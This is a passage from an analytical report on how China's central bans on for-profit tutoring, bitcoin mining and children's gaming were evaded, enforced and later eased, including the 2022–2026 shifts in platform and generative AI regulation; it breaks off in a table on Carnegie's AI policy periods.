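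Both designs have serious weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' model could not detect a fall in tutoring if the ban caused the same fall in every city, because the year effect would absorb it. They therefore estimated the effect of stricter enforcement, which may differ from the effect of the ban. Their measure of enforcement also counts news about violations, which may be more common where underground tutoring is growing, so more tutoring could raise measured enforcement. When they used only official documents, the pattern was similar but smaller and less precise. Their respondents were also better educated than average and had to remember spending from up to four years earlier.

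Ding and colleagues have only one survey wave after the ban, from a year of severe Covid-19 lockdowns. Their comparison with older pupils may also exaggerate the fall, because tutors who lost younger pupils may have offered more lessons to older ones. They calculated their margins of error from only eight clusters (two school stages in four survey years), which is too few for the usual formulas to be reliable.

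Both sets of results could be true if tutoring fell everywhere but fell less in strict cities. That doesn't fully explain why Liu and colleagues also found an increase when they compared younger pupils with senior ones, but they had only about 85 observations of senior pupils from before the ban. When they repeated their main analysis with the survey that Ding and colleagues used, they still found increases, but none was statistically significant.

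Total tutoring probably fell in the first year. Ding and colleagues have the better evidence on this because they measured hours, did not rely on old memories, and cite a separate study by Juanjuan Meng and colleagues which found that spending fell by a similar proportion. Liu and colleagues' evidence is more useful on the shift to individual lessons and on which families lost out. Poorer pupils may have had both less pressure and lower marks.

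Estimates of how much tutoring fell therefore vary widely. The official count of institutions suggests a drop of more than 90%. Ding and colleagues estimate that tutoring hours among junior secondary pupils fell by about two-thirds in the first year, but Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with a much smaller fall. Nobody has a national total for underground lessons, so the actual reduction is unknown.

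### Where the lessons went

Tutoring could continue without the companies because it needs little more than a teacher and a room. According to Bloomberg's *China’s $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023), many teachers who had taught large classes for the big companies began to teach small groups or single pupils, partly to avoid inspectors. They charged each family more to make up for the smaller classes. One mother in Shanghai was paying 50% more than before, and another was paying almost twice as much.

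Higher prices explain how spending can rise while teaching falls. If the price of a lesson doubles and a family takes a third fewer lessons, it spends a third more. When a teacher moves from a class of twenty to a single pupil, nineteen children lose a lesson even if the teacher's hours stay the same. The children who keep their lessons are likely to be those whose parents can pay. Another Shanghai mother told Reuters that a private tutor could cost up to 800 yuan a class, and that the policy would widen the gap between rich pupils and everyone else.

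Other classes continued under new names. Bloomberg's reporter found a company in central Shanghai that advertised mathematics as "thinking" and Chinese as "literary linguistics". An English school in Zhejiang province laid off 60% of its staff and then taught science in English, without calling the lessons English classes. In Liu and colleagues' data, most children who had tutoring still had it at an institution, and listings on a popular map app showed little fall in the number of tutoring centres. Relabelling may explain both findings, though some of the listings may have been out of date.

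Some of the displaced tutoring moved into the state school system. Public school teachers gave illegal lessons after hours to supplement their pay. In *After School Tutoring Persists Despite “Double-Reduction” Policy*, Nguyen and Feng describe a student who called the local education authority more than ten times in an hour to report his own school for holding extra classes during a national holiday.

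Sixth Tone's commentary had predicted much of this within two weeks of the ban. It argued that the policy restricted the supply of tutoring without reducing demand, because children still had to compete for places at good schools and universities. In *What happens when you restrict tutoring, but the competition remains?*, Pedro (2026) reports from a review of the research by Yu Zhu and Vít Šťastný that the pressure had not simply disappeared five years later. In December 2026 the central authorities issued guidelines to extend compulsory education and put more emphasis on pupils' health. Experts quoted in the Global Times' *China charts course for healthier students, more equitable basic education* (2026) saw the guidelines as a move away from exam scores. Such changes might do more to reduce demand, but they will take years to have an effect.

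### What became of the companies

A company's size largely determined how it responded. Cheng (2025) interviewed and surveyed people in the industry for a doctoral thesis, *The impact of blunt force regulation on the shadow education market*, and found that large companies used their resources to move into legal businesses, while small and medium-sized ones closed or went underground. Gaps in enforcement also allowed some large companies to keep running illegal classes. Tutors lost income and career security, but their trust in the government stayed high, and they trusted the central government more than local authorities. People in China may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they distrust the government, but the answers are consistent with the lack of organized resistance to the ban.

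New Oriental shows how far a large tutoring company could move into other businesses. New Oriental (2026) reported that its revenue rose 15.5% to $5.66 billion in the financial year to May 2026, and that it expected growth of 14% to 18% the following year. In the three months to May 2026, its non-academic courses had about 1.07 million enrolments and its learning devices had about 326,000 paying users. It also prepares adults for exams, advises students who want to study abroad, and owns East Buy, which sells food and other goods by livestream. The policy thus redirected the company, although Beijing presumably did not intend to move it into online food sales.

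TAL's recovery is less well documented. The Taipei Times reported that by 2024 both companies were hiring for thousands of positions and had again opened more learning centres. Their shares were at their highest average level since 2021, but still far below their value before the ban.

Even the legal business remained exposed to political pressure. In the summer of 2023, all of New Oriental's in-person classes in Hangzhou stopped after an internet influencer complained about them, according to a newspaper commentator in Beijing Review's *Complaining about tutoring*. A year later, the company told investors that the interpretation of education rules still posed "significant risks".

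### Enforcement since 2024

Officials have never lifted the ban on teaching school subjects for profit, but the most intense enforcement has ended. In 2024, as Beijing looked for ways to support the economy, a tutoring executive told Reuters that local inspections had become much less frequent that year. Active licences for for-profit extracurricular centres rose 11.4% between January and June. A mother in southern China said that tutoring schools had at first closed their curtains during lessons but no longer bothered. Executives still understood that they could expand only if they respected the ban.

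Regulators have since relied more on continuous monitoring. China Daily's *China strengthens oversight of off-campus educational bodies* describes a national platform where parents choose and pay for courses while officials monitor the prepaid fees. By 2026 the platform was using AI to search for covert academic tutoring, according to a market digest from the Italian Trade Agency (ICE). The system works best on companies that register, so it may be better at catching disguised classes than a tutor who takes cash at home.

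Penalties have also become much heavier. In January 2026, regulators in Beijing's Haidian district fined an unlicensed company 67.28 million yuan ($9.66 million), more than four times the fees it had collected. This was the largest such fine since the policy began, according to Caixin's *Beijing Slaps Record Fine on Illegal Tutoring Firm* (2026). The company had 18 insured employees and kept teaching after regulators first caught it. But it had already operated for 21 months by then, in a district famous for academic competition, which suggests that the chance of detection was still low.

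Five years is also a short time to judge how long the effects will last. South Korea banned most private tutoring in 1980, then gradually relaxed the rules because parents kept demanding tutoring. Ding and colleagues report that the number of private academies grew from 281 in 1980 to 14,043 in 2000. They expect China to do better because its rules are stricter, its agencies work together more closely, and its state schools now offer more after-school programmes. But their data end in 2022, before local inspections eased.

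## Why do local governments and users get round central bans?

China's tutoring ban depended on the cooperation of local officials, who had to enforce it, and families, who still wanted lessons. Beijing does not fully control either group, and most central bans have the same weakness. Officials often have their own reasons to leave a banned activity alone, and users look for ways to continue it.

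### Which orders officials carry out

Chinese officials receive more instructions than they can follow, so they have to work out which ones matter. O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, found that rural officials made villagers pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but ignored rules against taking too much money from villagers or coercing them. This pattern, known as selective implementation, differs from general weakness because the same officials could enforce very unpopular policies when they had to.

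O'Brien and Li trace the pattern to how the Party manages its officials. Each level of government supervises the leaders one level down, so a township head answers to the county and has little to do with Beijing. Superiors judge officials against a list of targets, and births and tax receipts are easier to count than abuses of power. The Party had also stopped running the mass campaigns that once put pressure on local officials from below. Mei (2009), in *Political Incentive and Policy Distortion in China*, similarly argues that officials distort central policies more because of political rewards than because of the money that decentralization brought them.

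A ban on a profitable industry reduces the local government's growth and revenue, which its superiors measure. The benefits, such as financial stability or less anxious children, are spread across the country and hardly show up in one county's results. An official who quietly ignores the ban may therefore get a better assessment than one who enforces it.

In a later comment, O'Brien went further, arguing that scholars often take Beijing's announcements too seriously. In his view, the centre issues more ambitious policies than officials can carry out, and the system works only because they can ignore many of them without punishment. If he is right, a ban may fade after a few years because Beijing could not enforce it, or just because it no longer cared much.

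Some of this research may be out of date. Based on fieldwork in four provinces between 2014 and 2017, Wang (2018) argued that the usual ranking of "hard" and "soft" targets no longer explains how officials behave under Xi. Repeated central inspections, like those that narrowed the gap between influential polluters and other firms, have also made it riskier for officials to neglect their targets. But local officials' interests still seem to explain much of what happened to bitcoin mining after 2021.

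### What makes a ban easier to enforce

A ban is easiest to enforce when it covers a few firms at visible sites, with equipment they cannot move. Enforcement is also easier when customers can do without the product and local officials gain nothing by ignoring violations. The table compares five Chinese cases on these conditions.

| Case | Operators | Visibility | Mobility | Demand | Local officials' interest |
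|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's share listing | One company | Complete | None | Strong | Little power to resist |
| School tutoring | Thousands of companies, then individual teachers | Low in private homes | High | Strong | Some jobs and tax |
| Bitcoin mining | Many, from single owners to large firms | High power use, but easy to disguise | High | Depends on the bitcoin price | Strong where power is surplus |
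| Children's gaming | Game companies and their users | Log-ins are visible, but not who is playing | Easy to switch to another account or app | Strong | Weak |
| Excess solar and car production | Large manufacturers | High | Low | Weak relative to capacity | Very strong |

The conditions can offset one another. Ant had plenty of willing investors, but their demand did not matter because one exchange could stop the listing.

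### The 2021 ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve a puzzle by guessing. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the shared record and receives new bitcoin. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. For the whole network, it is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Electricity is one of the main costs, so miners go where it is cheap.

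China's share of the world's bitcoin hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The decline therefore began well before the national ban.

Local governments had often offered Bitcoin miners very cheap or even free electricity to attract jobs and raise economic output, according to Time's *Why China Is Cracking Down on Bitcoin Mining*. The power often came from remote hydroelectric stations that could not easily sell it elsewhere.

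Local governments may enforce a ban on mining when the mines threaten a target on which Beijing has already judged them. This happened in Inner Mongolia, a coal-producing region with about 8% of the world's hashrate. In 2019 it was the only one of several regions to exceed an energy quota, and Beijing reprimanded its leaders. *A Chinese province powered 8% of all Bitcoin mining* (Barrett, 2021) describes how they blamed the mines. In August 2020 they took preferential electricity rates away from 21 of the region's 30 mines. In March 2021 the regional planning agency banned mining and gave operators two months to leave, even though the region planned to add twice as much coal power that year as it had in 2020.

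Many of the miners moved to Sichuan, which still allowed them. Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023) warn in *When cryptomining comes to town* that a local ban will probably shift mining to places without one. Moving was unusually easy for Chinese miners because they already did it every year, going south to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and returning to coal-burning regions when it ended. During the 2020 wet season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

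The national ban closed this route. In late May 2021 the State Council signalled a crackdown to protect financial stability and conserve energy, and on 20 June most of Sichuan's mines shut down, according to Society and Space. A week later the world's hashrate reached a low of 57.47 EH/s, down from an average of about 149 EH/s in January.

### Did mining in China really fall to zero?

According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported hashrate fell to effectively zero in July and August 2021. In September it was back at 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total, and in January 2022 its share was 21.11%.

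The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, which is plausible given how the researchers locate them. Most miners join pools, which combine the work of many machines and divide the rewards. A pool can see the internet address each machine connects from. Cambridge collected location data from four pools, which covered about 37% of the network in early 2021, and assumed that the rest was similar.

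A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, which makes a machine in Sichuan appear to be abroad. Germany had 3.06% of the reported hashrate and Ireland 1.97%, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either. But a distant proxy slows the connection, and a miner who reports a solution late can lose the reward. Chinese miners therefore had a financial reason to return to local proxies once the immediate danger had passed, and their machines then reappeared in the Chinese data.

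The shutdown was still real. Anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, which proxies do not affect. A single day's estimate is imprecise, but the fall to 57.47 EH/s means a great many machines were off in late June. The "zero" of July and August probably reflected both a large actual fall and much concealment, and the Cambridge data cannot separate the two.

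### How much mining came back

By late 2025, bitcoin mining in China had recovered enough that miners were discussing it with reporters. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported that China had 14% of global bitcoin mining at the end of October 2025, the third-largest share. The figure came from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Another firm, CryptoQuant, estimated 15% to 20%.

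The amount of mining in China is the country's share multiplied by the world total. Because the network grew about sevenfold between early 2021 and late 2025, that amount could have risen even if the share fell.

| Date | World hashrate (EH/s) | China's share | Mining in China (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | About 149 | 46% | About 69 |
| August 2021 | 121 | Reported as zero | Reported as zero |
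| September 2021 | 137 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 21.1% | 40 |
| October 2025 | 1,028 | 14.1% | 145 |
| Early 2026 | 1,066 | 11.7% | 125 |
| Mid-2026 | 940 | 12.2% | 115 |

The result for April 2021 is approximate because it uses the world total for January. The rows up to January 2022 use Cambridge's data. The later rows come from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and its successors, which use a different method. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes this method as a weighted blend of pool data, sales of mining machines and the use of particular control software. Comparisons between the two periods are therefore rough, but the difference is large. In October 2025 China appeared to have about twice as much mining as just before the ban.

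Sales of new machines also point to a recovery. Canaan, a large manufacturer of them, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to company filings cited by Reuters. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025, although Canaan said that uncertainty over tariffs had disrupted its American sales, which alone would raise China's share. Making and selling the machines remained legal in China, so the ban on mining left miners' main supplier in business.

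Although hashrate doubled, power use in 2025 may have been close to its level before the ban, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity. One exahash per second needs one megawatt for every joule that a machine uses per trillion guesses. If the average machine in China used 60 joules in early 2021, mining would have taken about 4,100 megawatts. In 2025, it would have taken 2,900 megawatts at 20 joules, which is typical of recent machines, or 4,900 megawatts at 34 joules, the figure for a popular older model.

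The ban looks more effective when compared with what might have happened without it. If China had kept 46% of the network, it would have had about 473 EH/s in October 2025, and the actual figure was 69% lower. But China's share had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points in the 19 months before April 2021, and if it would have kept falling without the ban, the ban prevented much less.

Much of the mining that left China went abroad. American hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Kazakhstan had 18.1% of the world total by August 2021, then suffered repeated power cuts, raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners. By 21 December 2021 the global network had recovered to 194 EH/s. The ban saved electricity in China for a time and moved some financial risk elsewhere, but it did not reduce mining worldwide for long. Research that Cambridge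 cites suggests that the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint.

### Surplus power and empty data centres

Much of the new mining seems to be in Xinjiang, a large, thinly populated region in the north-west. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites people in the supply chain who said throughout 2025 that brokers were shipping large batches of machines there. TheEnergyMag could not confirm this because no public data show where in China the miners are.

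Xinjiang has surplus electricity that it cannot send to other provinces. A miner there told Reuters that people were using it to mine bitcoin and that new projects were under construction. Someone at a machine manufacturer added that local governments short of money had built too many data centres, leaving power and computing space unused. A local government in that position loses income if it enforces the ban, because the electricity would earn little or nothing without mining. Bitcoin's rising price, which reached a record in October 2025, increased the incentive to mine.

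Surplus power matters because mining can harm the local economy without it. Benetton and colleagues studied 218 inland Chinese cities and their surroundings, and found evidence of mining in 52. Using difference-in-differences and adjusting for what made a city attractive to miners, they estimate that after mining arrived, annual investment in buildings and equipment was 19% lower, wages were 10% lower and local economic output was 8.2% lower. Chinese provinces fix electricity prices, so a shortage leads to rationing, and the miners probably took power that other businesses would have used. Official figures may not count what miners produce, which could explain some of the drop in output.

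These results raise the question of why so many cities wanted miners. *CryptoMining* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, mentions tax revenue and claims of benefits to the local economy. Officials may have believed those claims without checking them, or may have gained personally while other businesses bore the cost.

The best-documented case of an official protecting a cryptocurrency mine is that of Xiao Yi, who was Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. Between 2017 and 2020, a local company ran 160,000 mining machines there and used 10% of the city's electricity, according to Silicon UK's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption*. Xiao presented it as a model big-data business, told the company to "put up a performance" for visiting inspectors, and had government departments falsify figures for its power use. Even a site this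 large is hard for Beijing to detect when the officials who report on it are hiding it. The same problem could arise with AI data centres.

In August 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for taking bribes of about 125 million yuan. Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*, calls him the most senior official punished for supporting mining. Cao (2023), in *Former adviser jailed for bribery*, reports that he received six years for abuse of power, the charge that covered his help to the miners. Six years is still a severe penalty, but officials who tolerate mining without taking bribes may not think his case applies to them.

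### The December 2025 inspections in Xinjiang

Inspectors came to Xinjiang in December 2025. Industry sources told Harper (2025, *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*) that the central government had started an investigation after mine operators promoted their sites on social media. One source said about 100 EH/s was going offline, and an industry executive claimed that at least 400,000 machines had shut down.

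These two numbers are hard to reconcile. Harper based his power-use estimate on the Antminer S19, a common model that makes roughly 100 trillion guesses a second. At that speed, 400,000 machines produce about 40 EH/s, so reaching the higher figure would require much newer machines.

Within days, TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) gave a better explanation for most of the drop. A cold spell had led American miners to cut their power use, and pools that mainly serve North America had lost about 200 EH/s at the same time. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s, but most recovered within a few days, and only SpiderPool stayed down, by about 20 EH/s. Some Xinjiang miners may have switched off during the inspections and quietly restarted, which these data would not show. TheEnergyMag suggests that remote mines had previously been tolerated while their operators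 kept a low profile.

The estimate of 20 EH/s has since held up. Philpot's first *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* of 2026 put mining in China at 125 EH/s, down from 145 but still 14% more than a year earlier. By the middle of the year it was 115 EH/s, which Philpot's third-quarter update attributes to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. That explanation is doubtful, because the price of bitcoin had halved since October 2025, and between the two updates hashrate fell 14% in the United States and 12% worldwide, but only 8% in China. Lower prices alone could account for the fall in China, and they seem to have reduced American mining by about the same proportion as the earlier inspections reduced Chinese mining.

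### Limits on children's gaming

Beijing could leave most of the work of enforcing its limits on children's video gaming to companies, which check players' ages against their registered identities. Since November 2019 people under 18 had been allowed 90 minutes of online games on ordinary weekdays and three hours on holidays, with no play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and holidays, according to TechSpot. Local officials have little to lose from the limits, so children get round them mainly by playing on adults' accounts.

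*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 limits with records from Unity, an American company whose software many games use. The records covered about 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion Chinese profiles between August 2019 and January 2020. The study counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on at least six days a week (PocketGamer.biz, *China's game restrictions aren't working*).

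After the limits began, profiles were 1.14 times more likely to show heavy play in a given week, with a very narrow margin of error (1.139 to 1.141) because there was so much data. Zendle and colleagues had decided before the analysis to treat an effect as meaningful only if it reached 2.0, so they did not claim that the limits had increased heavy gaming. A further check that included the 2021 rule gave a similar result.

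The study is weaker evidence of evasion than its size suggests, because the limits applied only to minors and the records did not show players' ages. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and all of them obeyed, heavy play would fall by only 20%, short of the 50% fall needed to reach the study's threshold. The study estimated a rise in heavy play, which gives no sign of even a 20% fall, but an increase among adults could have hidden one. The measure also missed any child who cut down from three hours a day to one. There were also more profiles than people in China (about 1.4 billion), so many players must have had several, which would make some heavy players look like light ones.

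Surveys of young people avoid the problem of age and give a different picture of the 2021 rule. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, found that most adolescents complied and that gaming time fell among all gamers, including those who had not played heavily. Adolescents may not admit to borrowing a parent's account, so the true fall was probably smaller than they reported. But the 2021 rule was also much stricter and simpler than the earlier one. A game company can block every minor's account on a Tuesday more easily than it can add up 90 minutes of play across many games.

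Minors probably did spend less time gaming after 2021, although nobody has measured the fall with reliable data on both age and playing time. Some of that time went to short videos, which the gaming rule did not cover. The fall was a success if Beijing wanted to reduce gaming in particular, but the switch to videos cancelled part of the gain if it wanted children to spend less time on screens.

### The campaign against price wars

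Beijing is now asking local governments to restrain industries that it spent years encouraging. In July 2024 the Politburo warned against "involution", a popular term for exhausting competition that benefits nobody. The main examples are solar panels and electric cars, whose manufacturers built far more capacity than they could use profitably and then cut prices to keep their factories busy. A year later Xi publicly asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

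Solar and car factories are large, visible and expensive to move, so owners cannot hide them the way miners hide machines in a desert. The main obstacle to cutting capacity is that local governments want to keep the factories. Many attracted them with cheap land, loans and public investment, and now depend on them for jobs and tax. If excess capacity survives in these industries, poor information and mobile equipment are unlikely to be the reasons.

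Companies have obeyed some instructions and found ways round others. In June 2025 the leading carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days, after officials criticized them for passing the cost of price cuts down the supply chain. But dealers had been registering new cars as sold and then offering them as "used" cars with no mileage, which lowered the price without an official discount and inflated sales figures. Central policies have also conflicted. Solar manufacturers could raise prices by agreeing to limit output, but the market regulator, SAMR, reportedly warned them in January 2026 that such agreements might break antitrust law.

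Higher prices would show only that companies had temporarily cut production. If local governments let factories close after paying to attract them, that would be much stronger evidence that they had put Beijing's order ahead of their own revenue.

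## Why were the crackdowns eased?

Local officials and users weakened several of Beijing's orders, but the leadership also relaxed some itself. In March 2022 it began to wind down the campaign against platform companies. Regulators then softened one set of draft rules in 2023 and dropped another in early 2024. By 2026, however, they were investigating and fining platforms again.

### The turn in 2022

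A first hint of easing came in January 2022, when nine ministries and commissions issued a joint opinion on platforms. According to China Briefing's *Is China’s ‘Tech Crackdown’ Over?* (2023), the opinion repeated the usual warnings about monopolies and misuse of data but also endorsed the companies' technological advances and expansion abroad.

A State Council committee on financial stability, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, gave a clearer signal on 16 March. Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022) reported that the committee told regulators to finish rectifying the large platforms "as soon as possible", using transparent and predictable regulation. Agencies were also to coordinate with the financial regulators before introducing any policy that would significantly affect the capital market. Shanghai's main share index rose 3.48% that day. Atlantic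 Council's *Beijing’s message to financial markets* describes the statement as a reaction to a sell-off earlier that week, the worst since 2008.

On 29 April the Politburo adopted the same line. It called for completing the rectification, moving to "regularized supervision" and introducing specific measures to support platforms, according to the official summary translated in CSIS's *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022). Regulators also ended a nine-month freeze on new game licences that month. CGTN's *Chinese Vice Premier Liu He pledges support for digital platforms* (2022) reports that in May Liu told executives the government should support platforms and share listings by technology companies.

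The agencies took much longer to close their cases. The Milken Institute's *Time to Reassess?* (2022) cited the end of the Didi investigation in June as a sign of a more moderate policy. But the CAC fined Didi the following month and kept it from adding customers until January 2023. Ant's fine came in July 2023, just over 14 months after the Politburo's statement. So at first, easing meant that the leadership wanted the agencies to finish the open cases, which still ended in fines.

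In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the central bank's Party secretary, said the rectification of 14 platforms' financial businesses was "basically complete". A Peterson Institute for International Economics contributor to the DigiChina forum warned against reading too much into his statement. Guo spoke only for financial regulation, and neither the CAC nor SAMR had made a similar announcement.

### The economic pressure

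China's economy grew by 8.4% in 2021 but only 3.1% in 2022, its second-lowest rate in at least forty years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The government had aimed for 5.5% that year. A property crisis and lockdowns under the zero-COVID policy both contributed to the slowdown. The government ended the policy in December 2022 after public protests.

Investment in Chinese internet companies, which the campaign had targeted, also fell. In the first quarter of 2022 it was 76.7% lower than a year earlier, according to official research that China Briefing cites. The evidence on jobs is less clear. Internet companies reported 216,800 job losses between July 2021 and mid-March 2022, but the CAC counted 295,900 new hires over the same period.

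The leadership had changed course on platforms by the spring of 2022, so slowing growth and falling share prices are more likely causes than the events that followed. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure, and foreign investment turned negative that year. These later events help explain why the leniency lasted and spread to AI.

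### The softened rules on generative AI

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their models' output. The Carnegie Endowment calls this standard effectively impossible to meet. Developers train large models on huge collections of text that contain errors, and no known method prevents every false answer.

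Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published articles proposing specific changes. Companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu had a particular interest because it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month earlier.

The final Interim Measures came out in July and adopted many of the experts' suggestions. Developers no longer had to guarantee the quality of their training data, only to take effective steps to improve it. The measures also explicitly excluded models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so a company could train and test a model before the rules applied to it.

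The order of signatures on the document also suggests a shift in power, since it partly reflects each agency's influence. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. A standards committee linked to the CAC then drafted detailed technical requirements, which were still burdensome but made it clearer how developers could comply. The number of generative AI services registered with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Beijing also put off plans for a comprehensive AI law.

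The CAC kept its main demand, control over the models' political output, but eased requirements that no developer could have met. Those requirements would have left Chinese companies further behind OpenAI without making censorship more effective.

### The withdrawn limits on game spending

The second reversal was more abrupt. On 22 December 2023, the National Press and Publication Administration, which regulates video games, published draft rules to curb spending by players of any age. The rules would have set spending limits and banned rewards for daily logins, first-time spending and repeated spending (Shmatenko, 2024, *China's Regulatory Rollercoaster in the Gaming Industry*). Many online games depend on such rewards for income.

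Tencent's shares closed 12.4% lower that day and NetEase's 24.6% lower, according to *Tencent, NetEase Plunge as China Mulls Curbs on In-Game Spending* (Liu, 2023). The industry lost about $80 billion in market value.

The regulator began to retreat the next day, when it promised to "carefully study" public views, particularly on the two articles covering log-in rewards, spending limits and duels between players. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator approved 105 new games on Christmas Day, including some from Tencent and NetEase. Reuters then reported, citing five anonymous sources, that officials had removed Feng Shixin, who headed the publishing unit in the Party's publicity department. A source told the South China Morning Post that he had stepped down (Lim, 2024).

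The consultation closed on 22 January 2024. By the next morning the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website without explanation. Tencent's shares rose by as much as 6% and NetEase's by 7%. These gains recovered only part of the loss, since a share that falls 24.6% has to rise by about a third to regain its old price.

In March 2022, Liu He's committee had told agencies to clear market-moving policies with financial regulators. Investors' surprise suggests that the games regulator either had not done so or had misjudged the effect on the market. The episode resembles the dispute over Ant's listing, in which two agencies pursued their own goals until the leadership intervened. But this time the leadership seems to have wanted to protect share prices.

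Beijing retreated in both cases while the rules were still drafts. A draft is easy to withdraw because no company has yet spent money on complying and officials can present the change as a response to public comments. These cases are good evidence that companies, experts and investors can influence a rule before Beijing commits itself, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would give up a ban already in force. For instance, it never lifted the ban on for-profit tutoring, even though that ban eliminated far more jobs.

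### What eased and what stayed

| Part of the campaign | After early 2022 |
|---|---|
| Pace | Regulators finished open cases, resumed game approvals and kept a lower profile |
| Penalties | Didi and Ant still paid large fines, but new ones became less frequent |
| Tone | Officials praised platforms as sources of growth and jobs |
| Laws | The data, privacy and algorithm rules stayed, and new rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023 |
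| Agencies | The CAC and SAMR kept the powers they had gained |
| State shareholdings | State bodies kept their golden shares and bought new ones |

Officials eased the parts of the crackdowns that they can change without new legislation and can tighten again just as easily. Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism anticipated this in March 2022, interpreting the committee's statement as a sign that the regulations would remain but agencies would carry them out better.

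The biggest change to golden shares was in their purpose. According to the Peterson Institute contributor, officials first discussed them in 2015 as a way to reduce state control, by letting the government sell its majority stakes in large state firms while keeping some influence. By 2023 the state was using them to gain influence over private firms.

### Weak resolve or finished business?

A South China Morning Post editorial argued that Beijing had achieved its aims. The technology companies "have been reined in" and their owners "put in their place", it said, so the government could support them again. Regulators had restructured Ant, which is good evidence for this in finance. In a DigiChina forum, a contributor from the Center for Strategic and International Studies added that executives now understood what Beijing would not tolerate. He also thought that American export controls had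 changed Beijing's priorities, since it now needed private companies to invest in chips and AI.

The other reading is that Beijing backed down when the economic costs rose. The timing supports this, because the order to finish quickly came within days of a market sell-off and before the work was done. The Ant case stayed open for more than another year, and the leadership had not resolved its broader complaint about the "disorderly expansion of capital".

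Beijing went ahead with the measures that cost the companies most, however, which suggests that its resolve had not been weak throughout. It fined Didi after the easing had begun and made Ant complete its restructuring. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that officials were discussing a revival of Ant's share listing, but a year later the company was offering to buy back shares instead. The leadership seems to have been willing to act more slowly and with more warning to help the economy, but not to give up its new control over the companies.

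### Reassurance in 2025, enforcement in 2026

In February 2025 Xi met leading private entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, whose speech had preceded the suspension of Ant's listing. The meeting signalled that Ma was back in favour. In April the legislature passed China's first law devoted to the private economy, which promises private companies equal treatment and better protection from arbitrary fines. The law's value depends on whether courts and officials will enforce it against other parts of the state.

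Regulators became more active again in 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *'Not a crackdown'* that they made at least four announcements about large companies on one Thursday in June. Zhu Tian, an economist in Shanghai, told Chen that this was not another crackdown, but that memories of 2021 made worries about one understandable.

In the first half of the year, SAMR fined seven shopping and delivery platforms a total of 3.597 billion yuan for tolerating "ghost" food sellers, which trade under false addresses or licences. It also fined the platforms' legal representatives and food safety directors, according to *整治“内卷式”竞争！* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a SAMR press conference. *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (Yin, 2026) reports that in June SAMR proposed ten rules to stop delivery platforms from selling below cost or forcing merchants to join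 discount schemes. A July draft amendment would extend the e-commerce law beyond online marketplaces and their merchants, according to *China Moves to Govern the Platform Economy It Built* (China Economic Net, 2026).

The travel company Trip.com received the largest penalty, totaling 5.179 billion yuan, less than a third of Alibaba's fine in 2021, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). SAMR found that Trip.com had used its control of search traffic and its technical tools to make hotels deal only with it and offer it the lowest price online. In September, regulators began investigating units of Meituan and Alibaba, along with two other travel platforms, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026).

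These cases look more like Alibaba's than Didi's. SAMR investigated Trip.com for six months and explained what the company had done wrong. The cases also show that the state kept its powers when it eased the crackdowns.

### A cycle of confidence and growth?

In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment argued that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is healthy, and loosen it when they feel behind and need growth. Carnegie divided China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

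| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Low, as China tried to catch up | Growth around 6.5% | Lenient |
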